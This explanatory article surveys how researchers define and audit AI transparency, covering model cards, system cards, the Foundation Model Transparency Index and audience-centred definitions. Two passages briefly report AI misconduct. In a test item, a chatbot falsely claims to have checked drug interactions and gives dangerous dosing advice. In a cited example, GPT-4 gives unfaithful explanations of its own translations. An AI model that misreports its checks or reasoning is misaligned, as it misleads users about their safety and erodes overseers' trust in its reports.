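# What transparency of AI systems means to researchers and to users

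## Two kinds of transparency and the people who ask for them

The transparency of an artificial intelligence (AI) system is the degree to which people can see and understand how it was made, what it does and why. Developers pursue transparency by publishing reports on their models, and regulators by requiring organisations to explain automated decisions. It is the most widely cited principle in AI ethics, as Smith, Chopra and colleagues note in *Whose Transparency is it Anyway?* (2026), though the people who endorse it often mean different things by it.

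Part of the disagreement arises because an outsider can lack two different kinds of information. Procedural transparency is information about how a developer built, tested and governs a system, such as which data it collected, who ran the tests and who approved the release. The developer keeps a record of this and can publish it or keep it confidential. Behavioural transparency is information about what the system does and why, from test results to the reasons for a single answer. The developer's record does not contain the reasons for an answer. Modern AI systems learn from examples by adjusting millions or billions of numbers, and nobody, including the developer, can simply read the reasons off those numbers. Somebody has to test or analyse the system to look for them.

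### Process, behaviour and outcome

The Partnership on AI, a non-profit organisation that develops shared practices for the field, published an early statement of the distinction. In *A Multistakeholder Approach Towards Evaluating AI Transparency Mechanisms*, Lucic, Srikumar and colleagues (2021) complained that researchers used "transparency", "interpretability" and "explainability" interchangeably, and offered definitions. They defined process-based transparency as insight into the whole pipeline from development to production: the model's intended use, the origin of the data, the team responsible and the metrics for evaluation. Behavior-based transparency is insight into how a model makes decisions, "from an algorithmic or mathematical perspective".

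A small decision tree provides the second kind by itself, since a person can follow its branches. For most models, an analyst needs a separate method. Lucic and colleagues mention one, SHAP, which divides a prediction among the inputs. If a model scores a loan application, SHAP assigns some points to the applicant's income and some to a missed payment, and the points add up to the difference between this score and the average score. Another method is the counterfactual example, a changed version of the input that would have produced a different result, such as the same application with a higher income.

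The same analysis can then lead to different explanations. An end-user might want only a ranked list of the factors that mattered most, while an engineer wants a plot of every value for every case. Some people may not need the analysis. Lucic and colleagues suggest that an executive deciding whether to deploy a model across a company would learn more from a document about how the developer made it than from SHAP values for five cases. This is plausible but untested, since the paper is a plan for a study and contains no results. The plan was prompted by an earlier finding from the same organisation that the explanation tools in use served almost exclusively the people who build, validate or deploy models.

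The UK Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), which enforces data protection law, made a similar distinction in its 2020 guidance with the Alan Turing Institute, the national institute for data science and AI. *What goes into an explanation?*, one part of that guidance, is for organisations that use AI to make or support decisions about people. A process-based explanation shows that the organisation followed good practice in designing and using the system, while an outcome-based explanation clarifies the result of a particular decision in everyday language.

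The ICO applies this division to six subjects: rationale, responsibility, data, fairness, safety and performance, and impact. For data, the process-based part covers where the training data came from and how its quality was checked, while the outcome-based part covers which facts about the applicant were used in the decision. For fairness, the process-based part covers the steps the organisation took against bias, and the outcome-based part covers whether similar people got the same result. Strictly speaking, responsibility has only a process-based part, though the applicant still needs to know how to ask for a human review.

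"Outcome" here is narrower than "behaviour" because it concerns one decision about one person, whereas Lucic and colleagues also include accounts of a model as a whole. Test results fit awkwardly into both schemes because a test is a step the developer took, but its result measures what the system does. Lucic and colleagues list evaluation metrics under process. The ICO also lists a system's overall accuracy in testing under process, but it tells organisations to show test results next to the decision, as part of the outcome-based explanation.

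In 2021 "behaviour" meant how a model reaches its decisions, but the word has since widened. Chatbots refuse requests, invent facts and give way when a user insists, and these actions are hard to describe as decisions about a case. Developers now test for this conduct and call it behaviour. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for its models Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, for example, includes an "automated behavioral audit", and *Knowledge Cards* (2026) sums up the purpose of AI documentation as a record of "how it was built and how it behaves". In this wider sense, a test involves both procedural information, such as who ran it, on which questions and under what conditions, and behavioural information about how the system performed.

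Both the labels and the definitions vary. *Through the Looking-Glass* (2024), a paper on AI in companies, uses "procedural transparency" for how a system operates in context and fits into the organisation around it, rather than how the developer built it.

### Datasheets, model cards and system cards

Most of what developers publish follows one of a few formats. One is the datasheet, which a dataset's creators write to describe it to potential users. In *Datasheets for Datasets*, Gebru, Morgenstern and colleagues (2018) took the idea from electronics, where every component comes with a sheet of operating characteristics and test results. Their questions fall into seven groups: motivation, composition, collection process, preprocessing and labelling, uses, distribution, and maintenance. They worded the questions to discourage yes-or-no answers and did not want software to fill in the sheet,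 because one of its purposes is to make the creators think about what they are collecting before they collect it. They also state that a datasheet does not prove what a dataset contains.

A model card describes a trained model. In the original proposal, Mitchell, Wu and colleagues (2018), in *Model Cards for Model Reporting*, it is one to two pages long, and whoever releases the model writes it. It has nine sections:

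- model details, such as the developer, version and licence
- intended use, including uses that are out of scope
- factors, such as the groups of people or conditions across which performance may vary
- metrics
- evaluation data
- training data
- quantitative analyses
- ethical considerations
- caveats and recommendations

The factors and the analyses were central to the proposal. An average can hide a failure. Gebru and colleagues cite a study of three commercial programs that guessed gender from photographs almost perfectly for lighter-skinned men but had error rates as high as 33% for darker-skinned women. A model card would show results for each group, and for combinations such as age and gender. Mitchell and colleagues intended the cards for many readers, from developers choosing between models to policymakers and people whom a model affects, and two pages is little space to serve them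 all. They also allowed developers to leave out details of the training data, which they noted may be impossible to provide in practice.

System cards cover the whole system because some risks arise only when a model is combined with other parts. A chatbot, for example, also has an interface, filters, instructions and connections to other software. *Blueprints of Trust* (Sidhpurwala, Fox and colleagues, 2025) says that Meta formalised the idea, and it groups the usual contents into four categories: an overview with intended uses, details of the model and data, evaluation results, and limitations with known biases. Developers write the cards, but for different readers. Meta published 22 cards to explain to ordinary users how Facebook and Instagram rank what they see. OpenAI and Anthropic publish long technical reports with each major model, which outside specialists and organisations adopting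 the model can use. Microsoft's "Transparency Notes" serve much the same purpose. The paper warns that the lack of a common structure makes products hard to compare.

None of these documents belongs wholly to one kind of transparency. The datasheet comes closest to being purely procedural, since it describes data before any model exists. In a model card, the developer's name and the description of the training data are procedural, and the error rates for each group are behavioural. The large system cards lean heavily towards behaviour, so a developer can publish a great deal and still reveal little about how it made the system. Anthropic's card for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 runs to more than 200 pages, and its section on training data and process takes up about one. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) has one sentence on the training data, a paragraph on how the company trains its models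 to reason, and long chapters of test results and safeguards.

The system prompt and the reasoning trace are two further sources of information. A system prompt is a set of standing instructions that the developer, or a company using its model, places before the user's messages and that takes precedence over them. Neumann, Pi and Singh report in *Who Controls the Conversation?* (2026) that most providers keep it confidential. A reasoning trace, or chain of thought, is text that a model writes before its answer. *Measuring AI Reasoning* (2026) cautions that this text does not always represent the computation that produced the answer.

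### One question about two medicines

*Who judges the judges?* (2026), a paper on checking chatbots for compliance with rules, includes a test item in which a user asks whether they can take two medicines together. The user already takes an anticoagulant, a drug that prevents blood clots, and their doctor has prescribed ibuprofen for back pain. The sample reply is that the combination is safe, that the chatbot has checked the interactions, and that the user should take 400 mg three times a day. This reply is dangerous because taking ibuprofen with an anticoagulant raises the risk of serious bleeding. The reply also fails all four of the paper's checks for transparency, even though the assurance that the chatbot checked the interactions looks like an explanation.

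A lot of information could accompany or underlie that reply. The table sorts some of it by kind and by the people it would plausibly help.

| Information | Kind | Whom it would help, and with what |
|---|---|---|
| Sources and end date of the training data | Procedural | Builder: whether to connect an up-to-date drug database. Researcher: whether the model saw the test questions in training |
| Who tested the medical answers, and on what questions | Procedural | Builder and researcher: how far to believe the score |
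| Instructions on medical questions in the system prompt | Procedural | Researcher: whether a fault lies in the model or in its instructions |
| Whom to tell about a wrong answer | Procedural | Person asking: how to get it corrected |
| How often the system misses a harmful combination | Behavioural | Builder: whether to offer the feature at all |
| Whether the answer changes when the user rewords the question | Behavioural | Builder and researcher: how stable the system is |
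| A link to the official leaflet for the medicine | Behavioural | Person asking: a way to check this answer |
| What the answer depends on, and when to ask a pharmacist | Behavioural | Person asking: whether to act on it |
| The reasoning trace | Behavioural | Researcher: signs of how the error arose |

The person has one decision to make, probably within minutes. An accuracy rate is of limited use because it doesn't show whether this particular answer is wrong. The person can act on a link to the leaflet or a plain statement of limits. *Performance of a domain-specific large language model in answering patient questions* (2026), a study of a psychiatric chatbot, notes that questions about drug interactions are mostly "highly context-dependent" and that a clinician should answer them. If that is right, the most valuable sentence in the reply may be the one that sends the person to a pharmacist,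 and it should come early. The summary of *Explaining decisions made with AI*, guidance from the regulator ICO, advises organisations to give the most important explanation first and put the rest in further layers, so that people are not overwhelmed.

The accuracy rate matters a great deal to a company that wants to build a medicines app on the same model. Suppose the app will receive 10,000 questions a month, 1,000 of them about harmful combinations. If the model misses 5% of those, 50 people a month will get false reassurance. General health scores in system cards give the company only a rough idea of how often the model will miss a harmful combination, and the scores can change. OpenAI revised Astra's results on HealthBench, a set of test conversations about health, 19 days after publication because it had misconfigured the test. *Evaluating a large language model (ChatGPT-5) for detecting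 potential drug–drug interactions* (Ceylan, Ekin and colleagues, 2026) is a closer match because it compares the chatbot with an established interaction checker. But its patients were in intensive care, where people take many drugs at once, and an app for the general public would face other questions.

A safety researcher is less interested in ibuprofen than in the chatbot's claim to have checked. The researcher wants to know whether it looked anything up, whether it makes such claims in other fields, and whether the developer's own tests would have caught this. Anthropic reports a relevant tendency in Mythos 5.1. On factual questions without access to sources, the model declines to answer less often than Mythos 5 did, and it gives both more correct and more incorrect answers. A researcher who has the test questions and settings can investigate this further, but the person with the two boxes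 of tablets can do very little with it.

The example also separates what people say they want, what they get, and what would help them. In a survey, this person might say that they want to know what data the chatbot learned from. The app may give them a line of small print about mistakes. It may take different information to keep them from taking the tablets. Surveys and interviews are evidence of what people say they want, and audits of documents and products are evidence of what they get. Only an experiment, in which some people see the information and others do not, can establish whether it improves their decisions.

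### Researchers and builders

Researchers need different kinds of transparency depending on what they study. Someone who studies a model's internals needs the model itself, or at least its raw output. For *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So*, Hao, Chen and colleagues (2026) inserted sentences into reasoning traces to see whether the answers would change. They could do this only with openly available models, because the companies behind closed models do not release the raw traces. Someone who studies documentation mainly needs complete, comparable documents. Neumann and colleagues, who study how people use AI, wanted to show people realistic system prompts and relied partly on prompts that online communities had collected. A safety researcher who doubts a developer's result needs enough access to repeat the test.

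Builders are the people who develop models or make products with them. They often have technical training, and many studies of "stakeholders" in effect let them stand in for researchers. Smith and colleagues surveyed 250 end-users, 94 builders and 56 policymakers, defining builders as technical developers and members of product teams, but had no separate group of researchers. In *Data Cards*, Pushkarna, Zaldivar and Kjartansson (2022) designed a format for documenting datasets. They worked with 12 teams at one large technology company, surveyed 191 people there and ran a three-day study with 30 of its experts. Outsiders took part mainly through a focus group of nine, which included academics. The format is explicitly for readers with access to technical expertise, and the paper recommends something else for ordinary users.

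The substitution matters because an outside researcher cannot fill a gap in a document by asking a colleague, as a builder often can. A builder wants to know whether a model will work in a product, while a researcher may be looking for evidence that the developer's claims about it are wrong. Job titles don't reliably separate the two groups, since many research scientists work at AI companies, and some were on teams that Pushkarna and colleagues worked with. It is more informative to ask whether the respondents were judging their own employer's system or someone else's, and whether they could see anything that the public could not.

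## How researchers have defined transparency

Lucic and colleagues separated information about process from information about behaviour. Many other definitions start from a model and describe what it would take to understand it. Greif observes in *Models, Algorithms, and the Subjects of Transparency* that "transparency" sometimes means a property of an AI system and sometimes means what a person can know about it. In the first sense, a system is transparent or not regardless of who is looking at it. In the second, the same system can be transparent to an engineer and opaque to a patient, so a definition has to specify whose understanding counts.

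### Six terms and one small model

In *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, Lipton (2016) complained that researchers called models "interpretable" without explaining what they meant, and set out three senses in which a model can be transparent. In *Transparency in Complex Computational Systems*, Creel (2020) proposed another three for scientists who depend on software they cannot fully understand.

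An invented model can illustrate all six. Suppose a hospital wants to warn doctors when a patient might bleed after taking ibuprofen. Its program starts from a risk of 1%. It adds 4 percentage points if the patient takes an anticoagulant, 2 if the patient has had a stomach ulcer and 2 if the patient is over 75. It displays a warning when the total reaches 5%. The hospital's analysts obtained these figures by linear regression, a standard method for finding the weights that best fit past records.

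| Term | Proposed by | What a person must know or be able to do | In the hospital's model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulatability | Lipton | Work through the whole model in a reasonable time | A doctor can add up any patient's total in their head |
| Decomposability | Lipton | Give a plain meaning to every input, weight and calculation | The 4 is the extra risk that goes with an anticoagulant |
| Algorithmic transparency | Lipton | Understand the method that trained the model | Linear regression normally has a single best answer, so another analyst with the same records would get the same weights |
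| Functional transparency | Creel | Know the rule that turns inputs into outputs | Add the points and warn at 5% |
| Structural transparency | Creel | Know how the code carries out the rule | Which part of the program looks up the ulcer, which part adds, and how they fit together |
| Run transparency | Creel | Know what happened on one occasion, including the data and hardware | What the program read in this patient's record this morning, and on which machine |

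The model does well on all six because it is tiny. If it had 3,000 inputs, nobody could work through it by hand in a reasonable time, although every step would still be an addition. Lipton concludes that no type of model is transparent by nature. A long enough list of rules can be harder to follow than a compact neural network, the type of model behind most modern AI, in which many simple units pass numbers to one another. A large model can also take little work to use. A decision tree that asks ten yes-or-no questions can have 1,024 endpoints, too many to take in at once, but getting a result for any one patient takes only ten answers.

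Decomposability fails when a model's inputs have no plain meaning. If the analysts replaced "over 75" with an anonymous blend of forty laboratory values, the doctor could still do the sum but could not explain what the numbers stood for. Even a weight with a plain meaning can mislead. In Lipton's example, flu vaccination may appear to raise or lower the risk of flu, depending on whether the model also includes old age, infancy and weak immunity. In the hospital's model, leaving out age would probably increase the weight for anticoagulants, since older people take them more often.

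Later writers have changed what Lipton's terms mean. For Lipton, algorithmic transparency concerns the training method. Engineers can prove that linear regression will settle on one answer, even for data they have not yet seen, but in 2016 they could not prove anything comparable for deep neural networks. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026) uses the same phrase for a fully open path from input to output, which is closer to Creel's functional transparency. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (2019) surveys the field and treats the three terms as levels, so that any simulatable model is also decomposable and algorithmically transparent. The blend of laboratory values shows that this does not follow from Lipton's definitions.

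Creel argues that each of the other three forms can exist without the rest. Scientists can know the rule and still run faulty code. Researchers on the Dark Energy Survey, a cosmology project, ran the same calculation with two standard software packages and found coding errors that the field had not noticed. Sound code can also produce a bad result on a particular run. Suppose an ambulance crew does not record a date of birth and the hospital's program treats the missing age as zero. An 82-year-old with an old ulcer then scores 3% instead of 5%, and the doctor sees no warning. Reading the rule would not reveal this, and reading the code would show only that it could happen. One of Creel's own examples is a score for the risk of reoffending that counts past arrests. If the police arrest one group more often for the same conduct, the bias comes from the data and cannot be found by inspecting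 the formula.

Creel also considers simulatability too weak if it means following one calculation from start to finish. A patient person could trace every step a small neural network takes to classify a photograph and still not know why those steps lead to the right answer, or what the network would do with another photograph.

Lipton and Creel disagree about whether explanations produced after a model's decision count as transparency. Lipton says they don't, because they can be useful without revealing how a model works, and warns that a developer who tunes them to satisfy people may produce explanations that are plausible but wrong. Creel counts some of them as a partial form of functional transparency. One is LIME, a method that uses a much simpler model to imitate a complex one around a single case. For a diagnosis of flu, it might list sneezing, headache and the absence of fatigue. Creel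 accepts that the original system never draws up such a list, but engineers would learn from an odd item on it, such as a toe injury as a sign of short sight, that the system had learned something strange. The disagreement is partly verbal, since both think that such a list can be useful and that it is not the mechanism, and it matters in practice only if the reader mistakes the list for the mechanism.

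The six terms mostly describe behavioural transparency. Algorithmic transparency also covers procedure because it concerns the training method, and so does run transparency when it requires knowing how the data was collected. None of the six covers who approved the system or who answers for its mistakes. Creel writes about the opacity that skilled people face, and expressly sets aside cases where companies conceal information or users cannot understand it.

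### Understanding what a system does and how it works

Concealment and lay users are hard to ignore when the system is a chatbot. Liao and Wortman Vaughan (2023) consider both in *AI Transparency in the Age of LLMs*, a paper about large language models, the systems behind chatbots. They define transparency as enabling the relevant people to form "an appropriate understanding" of what a system can do, its limits, how it works and how to use or control its outputs. What is appropriate depends on the person's purpose, so someone who generates a poem for fun may need to understand very little.

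They distinguish functional understanding, which concerns what a system can do, from mechanistic understanding, which concerns how it works. Knowing that the hospital's program catches nine dangerous cases in ten would be functional understanding in their sense. Knowing the rule it applies is mechanistic understanding for them, but Creel uses "functional" differently and would call it functional transparency.

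Liao and Wortman Vaughan review four ways of providing such understanding. Model reporting is mainly procedural, while explanations and statements of uncertainty are behavioural. Published evaluation results, like any test, involve both. Each is harder to provide for a large language model.

Model reporting means describing a model in documents such as model cards. A developer can easily state the inputs and outputs of the hospital's program, but can hardly list everything that people might type into a chatbot or get back. Companies therefore tend to offer sample prompts and replies, and can pick flattering ones. Liao and Wortman Vaughan want reports to cover how the developer steered the model towards acceptable behaviour, since this shapes much of what it does. They also want reports to let readers try the model on their own material, because no author can foresee every use. Readers could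 then learn things about the model's behaviour that the author did not know.

The difficulty with evaluation results is knowing what the developer tested. One company may train a general model, a second may adapt it, and a third may build it into a search engine. Tests of the general model can help the third company decide whether to use it, but they may be irrelevant to an auditor who wants to know whether the finished search engine meets a standard.

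Explanations should at least be faithful to how the model works, understandable to the person who receives them and useful for that person's purpose. A chatbot will readily produce an explanation on request, but the explanation may not be faithful. Liao and Wortman Vaughan reproduce an example from Bubeck and colleagues' tests of OpenAI's GPT-4. The model translated "The doctor is here" into Portuguese with a masculine noun and explained that the masculine is usually the default. When asked which professions have a feminine default, it included teachers. Yet in a new session it translated "The teacher is here" with a masculine noun and gave the same explanation. A user who saw only one of these explanations would have no reason to doubt it.

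Showing users a language model's raw probabilities could make sound advice look doubtful. The model assigns probabilities to words, but a user who asks about combining two medicines wants to know how likely the answer is to be true. "Do not combine them", "avoid taking both" and "this combination is dangerous" mean much the same thing. If the model divides its probability among them, each looks uncertain even though the advice is the same.

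Liao and Wortman Vaughan mention that people affected by a system may need to know what recourse they have, but none of the four approaches is mainly designed to provide this information. The definition is about understanding a model or system, so it covers facts about the organisation behind the system only where those facts help someone understand or use it.

### Deciding whether a system deserves trust

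In *Users are the North Star for AI Transparency*, Mei, Saxon, Lipton and colleagues (2023) argue that policymakers and engineers talk past each other because researchers rarely state the ideal of transparency they are working towards. They propose that the ideal should be to give people the means to decide for themselves, rationally and with confidence, whether a system and its decisions are trustworthy.

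Some researchers attach three conditions to transparency. Information should be user-appropriate, meaning the person can understand its content, style and level of detail. It should be user-centred, so that it helps explain what the person has seen the system do. It should also be honest, which requires it to be true, as comprehensive as necessary, and not intended to deceive.

The emphasis is on the user's own decision because a company benefits from trust whether or not its product has earned it. The same explanation might help one person judge a system and persuade another to stop asking questions, so an increase in trust is poor evidence of transparency. On this view, a disclosure also works if it leads someone to reject an unreliable system for good reasons. Liao and Wortman Vaughan similarly call for appropriate trust, which should fall when a system does not merit it.

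Mei and colleagues sort the research by whether it concerns data, systems or outputs. The data category covers the material used to train the model and the handling of what users type in, and it is almost entirely procedural. The systems category covers developers' statements about what a product can do and methods for explaining it, so it includes both procedural and behavioural transparency. The outputs category covers evidence that a system performs as its developer claims and treats people fairly. It is mostly behavioural, though another team can reproduce a result only if it knows how the first team obtained it.

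Although this ideal puts users first, much of the information would reach them only through experts who read what users do not. Mei and colleagues value datasheets because they let other developers describe their products honestly. They doubt that ordinary users need the details required to reproduce a test, and warn that a company could use such details to overwhelm people and appear rigorous.

*Through the Looking-Glass* examines workplace systems that search a company's files to work out which employees know about which subjects. It divides transparency into three parts. System transparency covers what data the software uses and how, procedural transparency covers how people in the organisation use the software and under what norms, and transparency of outcomes covers the software's effects over time. In one example, the real expert at an English-speaking company writes in Japanese, and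 the software identifies a less knowledgeable colleague who writes in English as the expert. An account of the software could explain the error, but the real expert would not learn from it whether managers consult the software's list of experts (procedural transparency) or whether staff have begun writing more documents to appear on it (transparency of outcomes).

### Seeing, understanding and acting

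Defining transparency by its audience assumes that people can use information suited to them. Ananny and Crawford (2018) question this assumption in *Seeing without knowing*, which describes ten limits of transparency as a way to understand and govern algorithms. Several of these limits concern what happens after information becomes public. Exposure may change nothing if those responsible do not fear it and nobody can penalise them. An organisation can release so many records that the important ones are hard to find. Publication also leaves individuals to find, interpret and act on the information, though they may lack the time or means. Ananny and Crawford prefer to examine the whole system of people, institutions and software rather than only the program's inner workings.

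The audience-first researchers accept the part of this objection about understanding. Mei and colleagues' first condition already excludes information that its recipient cannot follow. Liao and Wortman Vaughan cite Ananny and Crawford and agree that disclosure without understanding can give people a false sense of power. They also report earlier work in which showing people the inside of a simple linear regression made them worse at detecting and correcting its mistakes, apparently because there was too much to take in. People may therefore use a model badly even if they could in principle work through it by hand.

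People's lack of power to act on what they learn is harder to address. Suppose the 82-year-old's daughter learns that the hospital's program treated the missing age as zero. She can do nothing about it if she has nobody to tell and the doctor has no way to correct the record. Liao and Wortman Vaughan propose pairing transparency with control, since many of the purposes for which people want information also require a way to change something. Lipton had similarly argued in 2016 that an explanation for someone affected by an automated decision should make claims that could be proved false, and should come with a way to contest them and have the decision changed.

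*Transparent to whom* argues that nobody can hold an algorithm to account without a critical audience. These replies concede Ananny and Crawford's point more than they rebut it. With transparency, the daughter can find out where to complain, but somebody else has to set up an office that will consider her complaint.

### Who decides what is useful

A developer that would prefer to publish less could also use the audience-first approach as an excuse, arguing that few users would read a list of training sources and that leaving it out makes the product clearer to them. *Through the Looking-Glass* notes that competition gives providers an incentive to withhold details of how and where they use AI. Mei and colleagues recognise that owners, developers and deployers choose the means of transparency, while lay users cannot. They also recognise that a company may want to steer users towards some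 action when the users want to find out whether to trust it.

The honesty requirement partly answers this, since it rules out omissions meant to deceive. But "as comprehensive as necessary" leaves open who decides what is necessary. In practice the developer usually decides, and outsiders can hardly object when something they have never heard of is left out.

A more effective reply is that "users" do not share a single set of needs. Suresh, Gomez and colleagues (2021), in *Beyond Expertise and Roles*, criticise earlier schemes that inferred what people need from their job or from a scale running from novice to expert. They describe people instead by what they know and, separately, by what they are trying to do. Knowledge can be formal, as in a textbook; instrumental, as in skill with a tool; or personal, as in lived experience. Each type can relate to machine learning, to the subject of the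 data or to the wider social setting. Behind people's needs lie two long-term goals, understanding the model and trusting it, and seven more immediate objectives:

- debugging or improving the model
- checking that it complies with rules or standards
- working out how to act on its output
- justifying an action that the output influenced
- finding out how it uses one's own data
- learning about the subject
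- contesting a decision

There are five tasks below these, such as assessing whether a particular prediction is reliable. One task can serve several objectives. For example, a doctor might assess a prediction's reliability to decide on a treatment, and a patient might do so to challenge one.

People in different jobs can have the same objective. Nurses as well as engineers can help debug a hospital's program, for example. A nurse who knows that ambulance crews often leave out the date of birth could find the fault before the hospital's analysts did. The nurse would need to know that the program uses age and what it does when the age is missing, but would not need to know any statistics. Similarly, a lawyer or an activist may want to contest a decision about somebody else. A developer therefore cannot tell which facts a person will not need just from knowing that the person is a "user".

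The evidence for this framework is modest. Suresh and colleagues built it from existing literature and their own discussions, then applied it to 58 papers and found that it could describe the people and needs in them. This does not show that a person's goals better predict what they will ask for than their job title does. But the argument about withholding information requires only that some people outside the expected group have a use for it, and the nurse is a plausible case.

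If so, the audience should determine where and how a developer presents a fact, but only rarely whether the developer publishes it. Layered explanations like those the ICO recommends allow for this, with a one-line warning on the screen and the training sources and test conditions in a separate document. Patients would not read the document, which is a good reason to keep it off the screen.

Some reasons for secrecy do not depend on what users find helpful. Mei and colleagues note that details of how a system works can help an attacker. People can also exploit a published rule. Lipton points out that borrowers can improve a credit score by regularly asking for higher credit limits, which does not make them more able to repay. *Through the Looking-Glass* adds that a warning can suggest the misuse it is meant to prevent. For example, a manager who reads that the software gives only a partial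 view of an employee's contributions may start to use it for appraisals. A developer with such a reason for secrecy can state the harm it expects, and researchers or regulators can then dispute whether the harm is likely and whether withholding less would prevent it.

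## What published documentation contains

Developers decide most of what goes into their documentation, and several research teams have audited its contents. The largest of these audits covered the short model cards that accompany freely available models.

### Thirty-two thousand model cards

Hugging Face is a website where anyone can publish an AI model for others to download. In October 2022 it hosted 74,970 models, and 32,111 of them (43%) had a model card. *What's documented in AI?* (Liang, Rajani and colleagues, 2024) analysed all of those cards. The models with cards accounted for 90.5% of all downloads, so popular models were more likely to have one.

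The team used a program that searched for keywords associated with each standard section, such as "CO2" for environmental impact. This method can detect whether a section exists but can't assess its quality.

| Section | All 32,111 cards | Cards of the 100 most downloaded models |
|---|---|---|
| Training | 74.3% | 81% |
| Limitations | 17.4% | 39% |
| Evaluation | 15.4% | 47% |
| Citation | 14.4% | 67% |
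| Environmental impact | 2.0% | 9% |

Cards averaged 191 words, and those in the top 100 averaged 521. Even the training sections had less detail than the table suggests. Only a third of them, or about a quarter of all cards, described the training data, and more of them covered technical settings. Evaluation sections tended to give one average for the whole test set, not the separate results for each group that Mitchell and colleagues had wanted.

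Two popular tools for building models automatically inserted the text in 542 of the 639 sections on environmental impact. Automation evidently gets a section filled, but it skips the reflection that Gebru and colleagues wanted from the people who write datasheets. Meanwhile, the share of cards with sections on limitations or evaluation was falling. These figures predate ChatGPT, so they are best read as a record of past practice.

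Liang and colleagues also tested whether more detailed cards affect downloads. One co-author, a Hugging Face employee, wrote detailed cards for 42 popular models that had no card or one of at most 100 words. The new cards averaged about 600 words and took 40 minutes each. The team compared weekly downloads in the three weeks before and after the change, both for these models and for 92 similar models whose pages it left alone.

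Liang and colleagues uploaded the cards in two batches, a week apart. Downloads of the 26 models in the first batch rose by 2.2%, and those of the comparison group rose by 2.4%. Downloads of the 16 models in the second batch rose by 29% (95% confidence interval 10.6% to 47.5%), while the comparison group showed no significant change. The researchers suggest that the Thanksgiving holiday may have hidden an effect in the first batch. This explanation is not very convincing, because the holiday fell within three weeks of both uploads and the comparison models went through it too. The larger batch showed no effect, so it remains uncertain whether cards increase downloads.

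A firmer result would still not show that readers understood the cards. People may download a model because a long card makes it look well maintained, without reading past the first paragraph. A card that readers did understand might reduce downloads, because some of them would realize the model was wrong for their purpose. To measure understanding, the team would have had to ask readers what the model could not do, or watch which model they picked for a given task.

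### What the better cards leave out

In *Model Cards Revisited*, Puhlfürß, Butzke and Maalej (2025) derived 43 requirements for what a model card should contain, such as explaining out-of-scope uses or naming who is liable. Their sources were 25 papers drawn at random from a pool of 83 on ethical requirements for AI, the European Commission's checklist for trustworthy AI, and three documentation formats, including the original model card. They then looked for these requirements in three earlier studies of model cards and in ten actual cards. The earlier studies had praised five of the cards, and the other five belonged to models trending on Hugging Face in early 2025.

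The five praised cards met 13 of the 43 requirements between them, and the five trending ones met 11. All ten gave some account of the data, the training or the results. Almost all explained the intended uses, but fewer discussed limitations or inappropriate uses. One of them, the card for the image generator FLUX.1, lists fact-checking as an inappropriate use.

None of the ten cards covered explainability, meaning how and for whom the model produces explanations and how their quality was tested, though nearly all the guidelines asked for this. This may be partly because none of the original format's nine sections is about explanations. Developers of large neural networks may also have little to report, but a sentence saying that nobody can faithfully explain the model's answers would still be useful to readers. The cards also gave no procedure for contesting harmful behaviour, which the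 daughter of the 82-year-old patient would have looked for.

Ten cards are a small sample, and one researcher at a time did most of the coding. But the selection favoured praised and popular cards, so ordinary ones probably do worse. Puhlfürß and colleagues suspect that developers treat cards as marketing, which would explain why uses get more attention than limits. The difficulty of writing about limitations may not explain the difference, because Hugging Face's research with users, which Liang and colleagues cite, found that both sections were among the hardest to write.

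### Scoring companies on 100 indicators

The Foundation Model Transparency Index examines the companies behind the best-known foundation models. Foundation models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, are large general-purpose models on which other products are built. Researchers at Stanford and other universities have published three editions of the index, most recently *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025).

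The Index has 100 yes-or-no indicators, each worth one point. In the 2025 edition, 34 concern the resources used to build the model, such as data, labour and computing power. Another 30 concern the model itself, including its abilities, risks and release, and 36 concern its later use and effects. Each indicator has a definition, notes on what would satisfy it and an example of an adequate answer. Two researchers independently scored every company, agreed 89% of the time and settled the rest by discussion. The companies could then respond to their scores, and their corrections and clarifications raised the average by almost ten points.

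A company earns a point for disclosing information, so a developer that clearly reports a bad test result scores higher on that indicator than one that withholds a good result. Since 2025, a company can also earn some points by stating that it lacks the information and naming the supplier that has it. All indicators count equally, so publishing terms of use adds as much to the score as publishing the size of the training data.

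| Edition | Companies scored | Average | Highest score | Who compiled the information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2023 | 10 | 37 | 54 | The Index team, from public sources |
| May 2024 | 14 | 58 | 85 | The companies, in reports to the team |
| December 2025 | 13 | 40.69 | 95 | 7 companies; the team for the other 6 |

The latest paper's abstract truncates the average score to 40, while the project's website, Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), rounds it to 41. The 2025 edition was still the latest in early December 2026. The models it scored, including Claude 4 and OpenAI's o3, have since had several successors.

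### How much of the fall is real

Stanford announced the third edition of the Index under the headline *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* (2025). The average score had fallen by 17 points, but the second and third editions scored partly different sets of companies. The nine companies in both editions fell by only five or six points on average. Much of the remaining drop comes from the change in companies. The four added in 2025 (Alibaba, DeepSeek, Midjourney and xAI) averaged 21.5.

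Even the smaller figure is not a direct comparison, because the team rewrote the test. Of the 100 indicators in 2025, 55 were new, 36 were altered versions of old ones and 9 were unchanged. Many became stricter. For example, a company could once earn a point for any clear description of several abilities, but now has to list the abilities it specifically trained for. Two of the nine companies, Anthropic and Mistral, also stopped preparing their own reports. That matters because a company can use its report to release facts that no outsider could have found. In 2025, the companies that wrote one scored about twice as high as the others.

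The earlier rise has a similar weakness. *The 2024 Foundation Model Transparency Index* kept the same 100 indicators but changed how information was collected. In 2023 the researchers searched for public information themselves, and in 2024 they asked companies for reports. The companies released new information on an average of 16.6 indicators each, so the public did learn more, though partly because the companies were asked.

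The best evidence of a decline is that companies stopped disclosing particular facts. In 2024 AI21 Labs said that it had trained its model on 1.2 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words), and OpenAI named Microsoft Azure as its supplier of computing power. Neither company disclosed the equivalent fact for its 2025 model. Meta gave both the type and the number of its chips in 2024 but only the type in 2025. Meta's total score fell from 60 to 31 and Mistral's from 55 to 18, while IBM's rose from 64 to 95 and Writer's from 56 to 72. Some large developers clearly became more secretive, but the 17-point fall is a poor measure of how much the industry changed.

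### Who discloses, and what they withhold

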